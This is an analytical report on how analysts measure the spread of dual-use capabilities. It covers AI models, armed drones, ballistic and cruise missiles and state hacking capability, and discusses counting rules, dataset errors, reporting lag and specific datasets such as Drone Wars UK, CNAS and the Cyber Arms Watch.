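# Measuring how dual-use AI capabilities spread across states and non-state actors

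## What it means to measure the spread of a capability

Governments, think tanks and academics keep lists of who holds nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and more recently drones, missiles and hacking tools. They use these lists to judge who will have a dangerous capability, and when, so that others can prepare for it or try to prevent it. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence.

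In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They also noted that American labs are not the only research labs. How long other organisations have to protect themselves depends on when another actor can find the same weaknesses, which nobody can observe directly. In August, more than 100 companies, including these two, had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). That is an estimate of how fast a capability will spread,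 and checking it requires defining the capability, listing who has it, and dating when each actor got it.

### Spread, improvement and latency

A capability is dual-use when it has both civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Software that finds flaws in encryption can help engineers repair them and spies read other people's messages. Uranium enrichment began as a military technology and now also supplies fuel for power stations, so a list of who owns the equipment is not enough to identify who is dangerous.

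Spread is the rise over time in the number or range of actors that have a capability. Writers on weapons tend to call it proliferation and economists tend to call it diffusion; "spread" covers both. The actors may be states or non-state actors, meaning armed groups, criminal gangs, companies or individuals acting outside a government.

A capability spreads when new actors acquire it, which is different from existing holders improving what they have. Nuclear specialists call the first horizontal proliferation and the second vertical proliferation, a distinction that the Federation of American Scientists sets out in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The article *Climbing the Ladder* applies it to cruise missiles. When a country fields more sophisticated missiles of a kind it already owns, the proliferation is vertical because the number of owners has not changed.

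Because the best AI models improve so quickly, it is easy to confuse the spread of frontier AI with the spread of a particular capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". The frontier is whatever the best model can do at a given date. Reaching it costs more each year, so the number of actors there may stay small. A fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, stays the same, and the cost of reaching it falls quickly once somebody has done so. For misuse, the relevant number is how many actors have reached a dangerous fixed capability, and that number could multiply while the number at the frontier held steady.

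Some actors could build a thing quickly but have not built it. This is called latency, and the standard example is nuclear. A state that can enrich uranium, or extract plutonium from spent fuel by reprocessing, has mastered the hardest step towards a bomb. Carlson (2022) explains that such a state has nuclear latency but does not necessarily intend to make weapons. It may want the technology for commercial reasons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes countries now considering enriching their own uranium because Russia dominates the world's supply and they fear disruptions.

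Nuclear latency, the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, is hard to measure. An essay at New Paradigms Forum, *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, takes the sceptical view that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could make a nuclear weapon if it really wanted to. In *Almost nuclear*, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compared earlier definitions and found that the number of latent states depends heavily on the threshold. As many as 69 states qualify if any civil nuclear programme is enough, but only five do if a state without the bomb must already run large-scale fuel-making plants. They also found that indirect indicators can mislead. One composite index used indicators that usually accompany the capability, such as whether a state had run a research reactor, and gave Colombia and Peru the highest possible score for 2001, though neither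 could make the material for a bomb.

### Five choices behind every count

The compiler of a dataset first has to decide what each entry represents, how much of a capability an actor needs to be counted, which stage of acquisition to record, which sources to trust, and what date to assign. Two careful teams that decide differently will get different totals even if they are studying the same events.

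A measure of spread may count states, groups, transfers or incidents. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts transfers, which include sales, leases, gifts and cases where a recipient passes drones on to somebody else. A country that buys drones on three occasions therefore has three entries, while a country that designs its own and never imports any does not appear as a recipient. Fuhrmann and Tkach count individual plants, and they recorded two facilities when Russia converted a single site from one enrichment method to another. Both choices are valid, but readers will be misled if they take a count of transfers or plants for a count of countries.

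Measuring spread also requires a threshold for what counts as having the capability. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) sets the threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a harmful agent together with some means of releasing it, such as a missile or poisoned clothing. This includes a tiny programme aimed at assassinations and excludes a country with a large chemical industry but no weapons. Officials and journalists often use the term "chemical weapons capability", which can describe either case.

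Then there is the stage:

- *Pursuit* is trying to get the capability.
- *Possession* is holding it.
- *Transfer* is receiving it from a supplier.
- *Use* is employing it.

Poor Toulabi dates pursuit from when leaders decide to begin a programme aimed at producing weapons, and possession from when they decide to produce and stockpile them. If no decision is on record, evidence of the activity itself is enough. Possession ends when the state destroys its stock or declares it and hands it over to international supervision for destruction. The distinction between pursuit and possession can matter, since Britain in the 1950s could have gone from researching biological weapons to holding them but chose not to. The stages also don't always come in order. For example, a gang that pays hackers to break into a bank has used a capability it never possessed.

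Weapons programmes are secret, so much of what is public about them began as a government's allegation. Journalists repeat the allegation, analysts cite the journalists, and after some years it passes for common knowledge. Ten reports that all trace back to one official should therefore count as one piece of evidence. Fuhrmann and Tkach required at least two independent sources to record a plant, and at least five indicating that a state had never pursued the technology to rule that state out. Poor Toulabi preferred open sources wherever they conflicted with government statements he could not check. He also distinguished states for which there was good evidence of no programme from those for which there was merely no good evidence of one, a difference that yes-or-no coding would lose.

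Any estimate of how fast a capability spreads depends on the date recorded for each adopter. A compiler can date a drone purchase by the contract, the delivery or the first photograph, which may be years apart. For several chemical programmes, Poor Toulabi could not establish a starting year and entered a question mark. An analyst who needs a number there will have to guess, and the guess will affect any curve fitted to the data.

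### Wrong entries and missing entries

Precision and recall measure the accuracy of a list of capability holders. Precision is the share of listed actors that have the capability, and recall is the share of actors with the capability that the list includes.

Suppose 20 states hold a weapon and a dataset lists 25 states as holders, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The 10 states wrongly listed are false positives, and the 5 missing holders are false negatives. These errors partly cancel, so the total is only 5 too high even though the list contains 15 mistakes. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the dataset lists the right states.

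Stricter rules usually raise precision and lower recall. If the compilers demand two independent sources for each entry, the list might shrink to 14 states, 12 of them correct, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 60%. Whether that is better depends on the purpose of the list. A false positive can do enormous harm. Suspected weapons programmes were the main rationale for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended them about a decade earlier. Someone deciding how soon to replace vulnerable encryption has more to fear from a false negative.

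In real cases, nobody knows the figure of twenty. Precision and recall can be measured only where the truth comes out later, through archives, defectors or inspections. After Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its chemical and nuclear programmes, British and American experts visited and found that the biological weapons programme long attributed to it did not exist.

### Why the latest years look quiet

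Recall is also uneven over time. A group may get a weapon one year, a photograph may surface the next, and a researcher may add the case to the dataset the year after that. Data for recent years are therefore the least complete, which can make a technology's spread seem to level off when it is accelerating.

Suppose the people compiling the data learn of a quarter of new holders in the year those holders acquire the capability, half by the end of the next year, three quarters a year later, and all of them after that. The table shows the situation at the end of year 5, again with invented numbers.

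| Year | New holders | Share on record | New holders on record | True running total | Recorded running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 75% | 9 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 40 | 29 |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 5 | 60 | 34 |

Each year, four more actors acquired the capability than the year before, and 60 actors hold it in total. The record includes only 34, with new arrivals peaking in year 3 and then declining, so the running total appears to level off.

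If the delay is known from past experience, an analyst can divide each recorded figure by the share of cases expected to have been reported by then. In year 5, dividing 5 by 0.25 recovers the true figure of 20. But one chance discovery more or less that year shifts the estimate by four, and if reporting has become slower, the estimate will still be too low. A more reliable method compares the count for each year as it stood at the end of that year. Here that gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which at least shows an increase, but it works only if someone has kept the old editions of the dataset. The final year of a dataset may also be incomplete. The CNAS dataset was published a year after its coverage ended on 1 September 2023, which left time for some late reports, but its final year covers only eight months.

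### Why AI is harder to count than hardware

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a commentary from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because missiles need factories and bombs need enriched uranium. Toner asks her readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under suspicion for the traces in the soil. She thinks AI does behave like that, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

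To possess an AI model, an actor must hold its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Developers keep the weights of a closed model to themselves and let people use it, if at all, through their own service. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The capability lag, which is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, is among the few things about the spread of AI that researchers can measure directly.

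The most obvious difficulty in measuring spread is that models can be copied. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Websites can take a model down, but copies remain on private machines. An observer then learns very little from possession, since anyone with suitable hardware could have a copy. Thieves can also copy closed weights, although no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

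Renting also complicates the count, because customers use a closed model without possessing it and may not have access to all its capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Counting all of Astra's users would have overstated how many had access to those capabilities.

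An actor shut out of one model may have several other ways in. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists theft, access bought through intermediaries, a comparable foreign release, and distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. In his mathematical model the actor gets the capability when the fastest route comes through. Each route has a constant rate λ, so that the average wait by that route alone is 1/λ years, and for independent routes the rates add:

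λ(total) = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

Two routes that would each take two years on average have rates of 0.5 per year. Together they have a rate of 1 per year, so the average wait falls to one year. An observer who watches only one route will therefore overestimate the average wait. Commey's sum assumes that the routes are independent, and a single leak could give many actors access on the same day, so real spread may come in jumps.

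He also separates getting a model from being able to use it, since an actor with the weights may still lack the chips or the skill. He treats substitution as specific to a task, because a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out an intrusion unaided. An entry reading "has a comparable model" would not distinguish between those two tasks.

Finally, much of the activity is private. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no logs with any provider. Developers also have private models, and models of this kind found the weaknesses in internet cryptography. Even a complete inventory of released models would not have included those models.

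## Counts of drones and missiles that states hold and buy

Published counts of the states with armed drones around 2020 range from 12 to more than 30. Most of that gap comes from what each compiler chose to count, and much less from disagreement about the facts. Drones and missiles should still be easier to count than AI models, because they are physical objects that someone has to build, buy and ship, and armies often display them at parades.

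### Records of deals and deliveries

CNAS lists 633 drone transfers between 1995 and September 2023, about 40% of them to Europe, 134 to the Middle East and 84 to Africa. The Filing Drawer's *droning on*, a newsletter article based on the same dataset, treats this total as a likely undercount because security data are confidential by default. Molly Campbell, who compiled the dataset, included military-grade drones of every size, armed or unarmed, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then destroy themselves on a target. Recipients include armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. The dataset counts ongoing deals as well as completed ones, so some entries may include aircraft that have not yet arrived.

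CNAS's published averages for Africa seem to understate the growth in transfers. CNAS gives roughly two transfers a year to the continent from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023, about a sixfold rise. But it also reports that 51 of the 84 transfers to Africa date from 2020 or later, which leaves 33 for the previous 25 years, or 1.3 a year. The later average seems to treat 2023 as a full year, since 51 divided by four is 12.75. Over the three years and eight months that the data cover, the rate is 13.9 a year. On these numbers the rise is more than tenfold.

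Military Africa magazine has compiled its own dataset for the continent, which Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises. The dataset contains 234 procurement records covering 1,959 aircraft in 34 countries since 1980. African states bought 1,054 of these, or 54%, from 2020 onwards, and the busiest year was 2022. The two datasets therefore show the surge at the same time, though they share few rules and use different units.

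The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps the longest record, which starts in 1950 and covers major weapons. It counts the items delivered under each deal and includes only drones that weigh more than 20 kilograms when loaded, which leaves out most hand-launched models. *Drone Transfers Data*, which the Washington think tank CSIS extracted from the SIPRI database, lists 181 drones that China exported to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, of which 163 could carry out strikes. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan bought just over 70% of them.

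Unit counts, like deal counts, do not show how many countries have drones. *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*, by Sanders, Butchart and colleagues, reports that worldwide transfers of military drones and loitering munitions rose from 736 units in 2001–2010 to 1,734 in 2011–2020. A few existing owners buying larger fleets could produce the same rise as dozens of newcomers buying two aircraft each.

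### Lists of holders

Finding out which states have drones requires checking them one by one. *The Drone Databook* (Gettinger, 2019) does this for 101 countries. Gettinger, working at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, spent a year going through official statements, photographs, videos, satellite images, social media and press reports. When he could not tell whether a system was still in use, he generally took the cautious reading. He concluded that 95 of the countries had military drones in active service, compared with about 60 in 2010.

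Gettinger sorted aircraft by maximum take-off weight into Class I (under 150 kilograms), Class II (150 to 600 kilograms) and Class III (over 600 kilograms). Of the 95 countries, 85 operated Class I drones, 44 operated Class II and 31 operated Class III. The often-repeated figure of more than 90 countries with military drones is thus mainly a count of countries with small reconnaissance aircraft. Class I also includes loitering munitions, which carry warheads and have little in common with reconnaissance drones. Gettinger could confirm 21,000 aircraft in service but thought the true number was probably above 30,000, because he had no overall quantities for several large holders, including China and Iran.

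Six months later, *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020) raised the total from 95 countries to 102. Some countries were added because they had newly acquired drones, such as Niger, whose National Guard introduced French surveillance drones in 2019. Others were added because Gettinger had newly discovered their drones. Ghana, for example, joined the list after its army displayed a small Chinese drone at a parade in March 2020, but the entry doesn't give the year the army acquired it. Gettinger also changed the date of one Philippine delivery from 2018 to 2019.

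Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns for controls on armed drones, keeps a narrower list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), which had 54 entries as of November 2026. It covers reusable armed drones with medium altitude and long endurance (MALE), such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The list is slightly broader than its title suggests because it includes Class II aircraft as well as Class III. Serbia, for example, qualifies with the CH-92A, a Chinese drone that Gettinger put in Class II.

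Each entry includes a short account of the evidence, which varies widely. Albania's aircraft show up on public flight trackers. Nigeria's first armed drones became publicly known in January 2015, when photographs of a crashed one appeared on social media. Discoveries like this depend on luck, and a country could stay off the list for years if its drones never crashed or appeared in a parade. Drone Wars UK says that other states may be operating such drones without its knowledge.

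For *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the political scientists Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann built a time series from 1994 to 2019 that separates countries pursuing armed drones from those that had obtained them, so that they could test statistically what leads countries to take each step. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), they report that 18 countries obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had them before 2011.

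### How many states had armed drones around 2020

*Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) used Gettinger's research to report that only 12 of the 95 countries with military drones were confirmed to operate armed ones, not counting loitering munitions. Another 22 were acquiring or developing armed drones, or had once operated them and probably no longer did. A further 14 had aircraft that could in principle carry weapons but very likely did not.

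| Source | Date | Rule for counting a state | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettinger | September 2019 | Believed to have carried out a drone strike | at least 10 |
| Holland Michel | March 2020 | Confirmed to operate reusable armed drones now | 12 |
| Drone Wars UK | Start of 2021 | Has armed MALE drones | 20 |
| Horowitz and colleagues | End of 2019 | Has obtained armed drones at some point | 21 |
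| Holland Michel | March 2020 | As for the 12, plus states acquiring, developing or lapsed | 34 |
| Holland Michel | March 2020 | As for the 34, plus states whose drones could be armed | 48 |

The largest count is nearly five times the smallest, and four of the six come from the same underlying research. When two compilers used similar rules, they got similar numbers. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) put the number of nations that "already have or are developing" armed drones at more than 30, close to Holland Michel's 34. The totals of 20 and 21 are also similar because having armed drones and having obtained them at some point are nearly the same test.

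Small details of a counting rule can decide whether a state is included. Gettinger lists Azerbaijan among ten strike users in 2019, but according to Drone Wars UK it ordered its first Bayraktars in June 2020. The difference is probably because Azerbaijan had already struck with loitering munitions, which Gettinger treats as drones and Drone Wars UK does not. The date of a count can matter too. France had flown unarmed Reapers since 2014, armed them in December 2019, and used one in a strike in Mali two days after the first test launch. A count that closed in November 2019 would have correctly left France out but would have been out of date by Christmas.

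France's case also shows that transfer records can miss when a state acquires armed drones. France imported the aircraft years before it armed them, and imported nothing when it did so, except perhaps some missiles. Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have since armed American drones that they bought unarmed. It can be hard to tell when a state armed its drones, even from inside the country. The Dutch government approved arming its Reapers in May 2023, and Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) already described them as armed in March 2025. The Dutch defence ministry did not confirm that they were flying with weapons until August 2026.

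Estimates of growth in the number of armed-drone states depend on the starting count. Comparing Holland Michel's 12 with the 54 on the November 2026 list gives a 4.5-fold increase. Drone Wars UK's own series rose from 20 to 54, a 2.7-fold increase, over nearly six years.

### Turkish and Chinese exports

According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), eleven countries gained armed drones between 2013 and 2018, nine of them from China. Of the eleven that followed in the next three years, six bought from Turkey and three from China. Since the beginning of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones from Turkey, and eight that already had some have added Turkish ones.

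The transfer data show the same change of supplier. CNAS dates the peak of Chinese drone sales to 2014 and finds that Turkey was the world's largest supplier by 2021. It counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65% of them (about 45 sales), China 26% (about 18) and the United States 8% (five or six). Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) attributes Turkey's success to a drone that generally costs less or performs better than its rivals and had been used successfully in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The United States had limited its sales largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement whose members commit to refusing most exports of drones and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

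China is still ahead in the number of aircraft supplied. The Military Africa dataset lists 587 aircraft from China, 325 from Israel and 291 from Turkey. More than half of the Israeli aircraft went to Morocco. These totals go back to 1980 and include unarmed aircraft, so a country that bought a batch of Chinese surveillance drones long ago adds more to them than one that bought three Bayraktars last year. The number of first-time holders is a better measure of which suppliers are bringing armed drones to new states, and Turkey has a large lead on that measure.

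The pace has since dropped, as Drone Wars UK's totals at successive dates show.

| Date | States with armed MALE drones |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 20 |
| May 2022 | 26 |
| March 2023 | 34 |
| End of 2023 | 43 |
| March 2025 | 48 |
| November 2026 | 54 |

The list grew by about ten states a year between May 2022 and the end of 2023, and has grown by fewer than four a year since then. Late reporting probably explains little of the drop, because the comparison uses published editions.

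Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* offers three possible reasons. Baykar, the maker of the Bayraktar, may have reached the limit of its production capacity. Most states that want these drones and can pay for them may already have them. Or buyers may be waiting to see whether one-way attack drones suit them better.

The group's list of states likely to acquire armed drones soon counts somewhat against the production explanation. If Baykar could not keep up with orders, a queue of first-time buyers should be forming. The list had 14 states in March 2023 and eight in November 2026, and only two of those eight, Angola and Bosnia, were waiting for Turkish aircraft. Angola's delivery was late because the government was short of money, and Bosnia's because of a tax problem. Existing customers may still face a queue, since Indonesia alone has agreed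 to buy 60 Bayraktar TB3s, but that would slow the growth of fleets more than the growth in the number of states with armed drones.

The list excludes one-way drones, so it cannot show whether buyers are switching to them. If they are, the list would show a slowdown even as the ability to hit distant targets from the air kept spreading.

### Entries that overstate

A country can appear on a possession list without being able to use what it has. Jordan bought six Chinese CH-4B drones in 2016, disliked them and put them up for sale. It has reportedly withdrawn them from service but is still one of the 54 countries listed. Kazakhstan has had Chinese Wing Loong drones since 2017, apparently bought for prestige, and it is unclear whether they work. Drone Wars UK counts two of them, while Mitzer and Oliemans, who catalogue military equipment on their blog Oryx, count four. Turkmenistan has displayed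 three Bayraktar drones at parades, but there is no sign that it operates them. A 2019 American military report found that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with one working CH-4.

Buying drones for show seems to be fairly common. Holland Michel cites a study of the Middle East by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, in which several officials named prestige as the main motive for acquiring armed drones. Acquiring them measurably changed how air forces behaved in only three of the study's seven countries.

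Other entries are doubtful because someone other than the listed state may be flying the drones. Drone Wars UK added Libya to its list in 2026, after Baykar named the country among its African operators and Reuters reported Chinese and Turkish drones at a base of the Libyan National Army, the force that controls the east. That army is not known to have people who can fly them, so contractors probably do. Somalia is also on the list. Its interior minister said in 2022 that Bayraktar drones were being used against al-Shabaab, but its defence minister denied it, and Turkey told UN investigators that the drones belonged to its own base in Mogadishu.

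Libya is also a false negative. Citing a UN panel, Gettinger recorded in March 2020 that Turkey had delivered at least 12 Bayraktars to the rival government in Tripoli, and that the government's own air force personnel operated them. Drone Wars UK did not count Libya until six years later. A single entry for "Libya" also hides that the two sides in its civil war acquired drones separately, sometimes from different suppliers, and that different people operated them.

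Removing Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan, Libya and Somalia shortens the list from 54 countries to 48. Whether to remove them depends on the purpose of the count. A drone flown by a contractor poses the same threat of air strikes to a neighbouring state as any other, and idle aircraft can come into use at short notice. Kyrgyzstan's president opened a base for its Bayraktars in September 2022, and fighting broke out on the border the next day. A historian of military skill would want the shorter list, but a defence planner should probably keep the longer one and note the doubts about these six countries.

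An entry can go stale without anyone deciding to remove it. Ukraine's Bayraktar drones, for example, struck advancing Russian columns in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion. There have been almost no sightings of them since August 2022, and observers disagree on whether Russia shot the fleet down or Ukraine is holding it in reserve.

### Drones that the records leave out

Drone Wars UK deliberately excludes one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets, and this is the largest omission from its list. Iran's entry therefore rests on two types of reusable drone, the Shahed-129 and the Mohajer-6, and the one-way drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers do not count. CNAS includes one-way drones, and in its data Iran is one of the top suppliers, with customers that include Russia, Tajikistan, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. International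 interest in these weapons rose sharply after Azerbaijan used them successfully in the war of 2020. The same years therefore show slower spread in the Drone Wars UK list and faster spread in the CNAS data.

Drones that states build themselves rarely appear in transfer records. Gettinger found 12 countries whose inventories were largely domestic and 20 with a mix of domestic and imported types. He also found at least 24 countries that had licensed foreign designs to build themselves. Pakistan's armed Burraq, for example, derives from the Chinese CH-3. Compilers have to decide whether to count such an aircraft as an import or a local product, which affects both the number of holders in a transfer record and the supplier's share. In the Military Africa dataset, nine African countries manufacture drones, with South Africa well ahead at 94 units.

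This gap is likely to widen. Baykar has agreed to co-produce its large Akinci drone in Saudi Arabia, Turkey has a contract for a plant in Kazakhstan that will build its Anka drones, and Serbia opened a factory in September 2026 to assemble Israeli drones. Once such plants are running, suppliers may ship kits, tools and engineers instead of finished aircraft. Counts of finished aircraft crossing borders would then fall even as more countries became able to build their own drones.

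Ordinary shop-bought drones are even harder to count. A CNAS (2024) study of the war in Ukraine lists among the war's main changes the ubiquity of commercial drones at the front and the use of first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers into a target by watching a live video feed. Workshops assemble many first-person-view drones from parts sold as ordinary electronics. A dataset of military-grade transfers leaves out both kinds.

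Possession lists sometimes include commercial drones that an army buys openly. Gettinger's entry for Australia includes 350 quadcopters from DJI, the Chinese maker of consumer drones, and Ghana's parade drone was also a commercial model. But he excluded anything that non-military bodies acquired. *Unmanned Ambitions*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes armed groups in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine building their own reconnaissance and attack drones from cheap over-the-counter technology. Suppliers would not report these purchases, and arms-trade researchers would not notice them.

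Lists of countries with armed drones also leave out those that can use unarmed drones to direct other weapons. In August 2014 a small Russian camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy, and precise artillery fire then destroyed more than 200 vehicles. Holland Michel uses the case to show that an unarmed drone can supply the targeting for a far larger weapon. Larger drones can also point a laser at a target for another aircraft's bomb, which American Predators and Reapers did more than 1,660 times between January 2010 and February 2017, by one Air Force tally. Export rules are also lighter for unarmed drones.

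### Missiles

The political scientists Simon Mettler and Dan Reiter, in *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict* (2013), recorded which states possessed ballistic missiles and when, to test whether possession is associated with conflict. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes and then coasts along an arc. A factsheet on the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 agreement whose members give notice of their missile launches, puts the number of states with ballistic missiles at roughly 30.

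Like the 95 countries with drones, those 30 states are a mixed group. They include the United States and Russia, whose missiles can reach any continent, and states with a few ageing Scuds, Soviet-designed missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres. A yes-or-no list is useful for counting newcomers but does not record what each of them could hit.

*Climbing the Ladder*, the study of cruise missiles mentioned earlier, deals with this by grading how sophisticated each country's land-attack missiles are. (Cruise missiles fly under power all the way, like small pilotless aircraft.) The study's dataset can therefore register vertical proliferation as well as new owners. But grading requires technical details for every type, and the most convenient source for those is often the manufacturer's brochure. Each entry also contains more facts, so there are more chances for error.

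### What a flight test adds

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) keeps a database of North Korean missile launches that begins with the first known test in April 1984. It covers missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, the threshold for the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime. CNS keeps a similar database for Iran. Entries give the date and place of a launch, whether it succeeded and, where known, how high and how far the missile flew.

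Height and distance together are enough to estimate a missile's range. North Korea often fires long-range missiles almost straight up so that they come down in the sea nearby. Suppose a missile going straight up reaches a height h. If R is the radius of the Earth (6,371 km), G the gravitational constant and M the Earth's mass, then conservation of energy gives its speed v when the engine stopped:

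v² = 2GM × (1/R − 1/(R + h))

The greatest ground distance D that the same speed could cover, on the best possible arc, satisfies

sin(D/2R) = q / (2 − q), where q = v²R/GM

Substituting the first equation into the second makes almost everything cancel, which leaves

D = 2R × arcsin(h/R)

For heights that are small beside the Earth's radius, this is close to twice the height.

North Korea's Musudan missile shows both the use and the limits of such a calculation. The army paraded it in 2010, and analysts who had not seen it fly estimated its range at between about 2,500 and 4,000 kilometres. North Korea tested it several times in 2016, and most of the launches failed. In a successful test that June, the missile climbed 1,413 kilometres and landed about 400 kilometres away, which the formula converts to a range of about 2,850 kilometres. The formula ignores air resistance and the height at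 which the engine cuts out. It also assumes that the missile carried a realistic load, which outsiders cannot check. A light dummy warhead would make the missile's range look longer than it is.

A 2012 list of the missiles each state held could have included the Musudan because it had appeared in a parade, but the list could not have shown that the missile was unreliable. The launch record shows when it first worked and roughly how often it succeeded. Satellites can see the hot exhaust of a ballistic launch, and the American, South Korean and Japanese militaries usually announce North Korean ones, so the record probably includes nearly all of them. Cruise missiles fly low and have a much fainter exhaust, so outsiders are more likely to miss their launches.

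Possession lists can be better than launch databases at capturing imported missiles. Saudi Arabia bought long-range DF-3 missiles from China in the 1980s and first showed them in public in 2014. It did not need to test them because China had already tested the design. With no known test flight in the kingdom, a launch database would miss Saudi Arabia, which a possession list includes.

Copied and renamed missiles also make the counts harder to interpret. North Korea obtained Scuds from Egypt around 1980, copied them, and sold its versions to Iran. It later supplied a larger missile, the Nodong, which Pakistan renamed the Ghauri and Iran developed into the Shahab-3. North Korea had flown the Nodong successfully only once, in 1993, before Pakistan and Iran tested their versions in 1998. A database organised by launching country lists the 1998 tests under Pakistan and Iran, although they also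 provided evidence about a North Korean weapon. A compiler who relies on the local names will count three indigenous programmes instead of one North Korean design supplied to two other countries.

These records cover armed groups worst. When the Houthis took over much of Yemen in 2014 and 2015, they seized the army's Scuds. No supplier or transfer was involved, and a list of states would still show the missiles under Yemen. The Houthis later fired missiles they presented as their own, but UN investigators reported in 2018 that the debris matched an Iranian type. Mitzer and Oliemans keep an inventory of Houthi drones, rockets and missiles in which they try to establish the origin of each, which takes far more work than listing the names.

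SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone of this type, carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms and can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. Its payload is too small for the CNS threshold, and Drone Wars UK excludes it because it does not return.

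## Estimates of states' hacking capability

Outsiders can observe missile flights, but they usually learn about a hacking tool only when someone finds it on a victim's computer. Governments treat these tools as intelligence secrets, and the best ones are the least likely to be discovered.

Hacking tools also stop working when software makers fix the flaws that the tools exploit. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines an offensive cyber capability as a combination of tools, vulnerabilities and the skills of people and organisations. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker into a program or device. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. The maker often learns of a zero-day because someone has noticed an attack. Once it repairs the flaw, the tool fails on every updated machine.

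A stock of hacking tools therefore needs constant refilling. If a team finds 12 usable flaws a year and each lasts six months on average, its stock will settle at about six, which is the rate of discovery multiplied by the average life. If the people who find the flaws leave, probably no more than one of the six will still work a year later. Even a perfect inventory of a state's tools would be a poor guide to what it could do next year, so people who compile these estimates look for evidence that lasts longer and is easier to see, such as official documents, military units and companies.

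### What governments declare and what outsiders perceive

*The Cyber Arms Watch* (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2022), written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, gives 60 states two ratings from 0 to 5. The declared rating uses only what a government has published or allowed its media to report. The perceived rating uses outside sources, such as other governments' indictments and sanctions, security companies' reports and news articles.

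| Level | Declared by the government | Perceived by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No official sign of an offensive capability | No sign of wanting one |
| 1 | Says it wants one | Has obtained or used spyware |
| 2 | An official or approved media report suggests one exists | Is working on getting one |
| 3 | A national strategy mentions an existing one | Has launched some form of attack, or could |
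| 4 | A defence document describes commands and missions | Has built it into its military |
| 5 | Documents also detail units, staff, budgets and methods | Has carried out several successful attacks |

Of the 58 states in the published results table, 21 reach level 3 or higher based on what they declare and 25 based on what outsiders perceive, but only 11 do so on both ratings. Ten states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, reach it only on the declared rating, and 14, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and Turkey, only on the perceived one. A list drawn from this dataset of states with an offensive capability could therefore have 11, 21, 25 or 35 entries, depending on how it uses the two ratings.

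Some of this gap comes from uneven reporting. Faesen and colleagues acknowledge that Western governments, companies and media publish more about their adversaries' operations than their adversaries publish about Western ones, which raises the perceived scores of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Germany's perceived score of 2 could mean that it has little capability, or that nobody has publicly accused it of using the capability it has.

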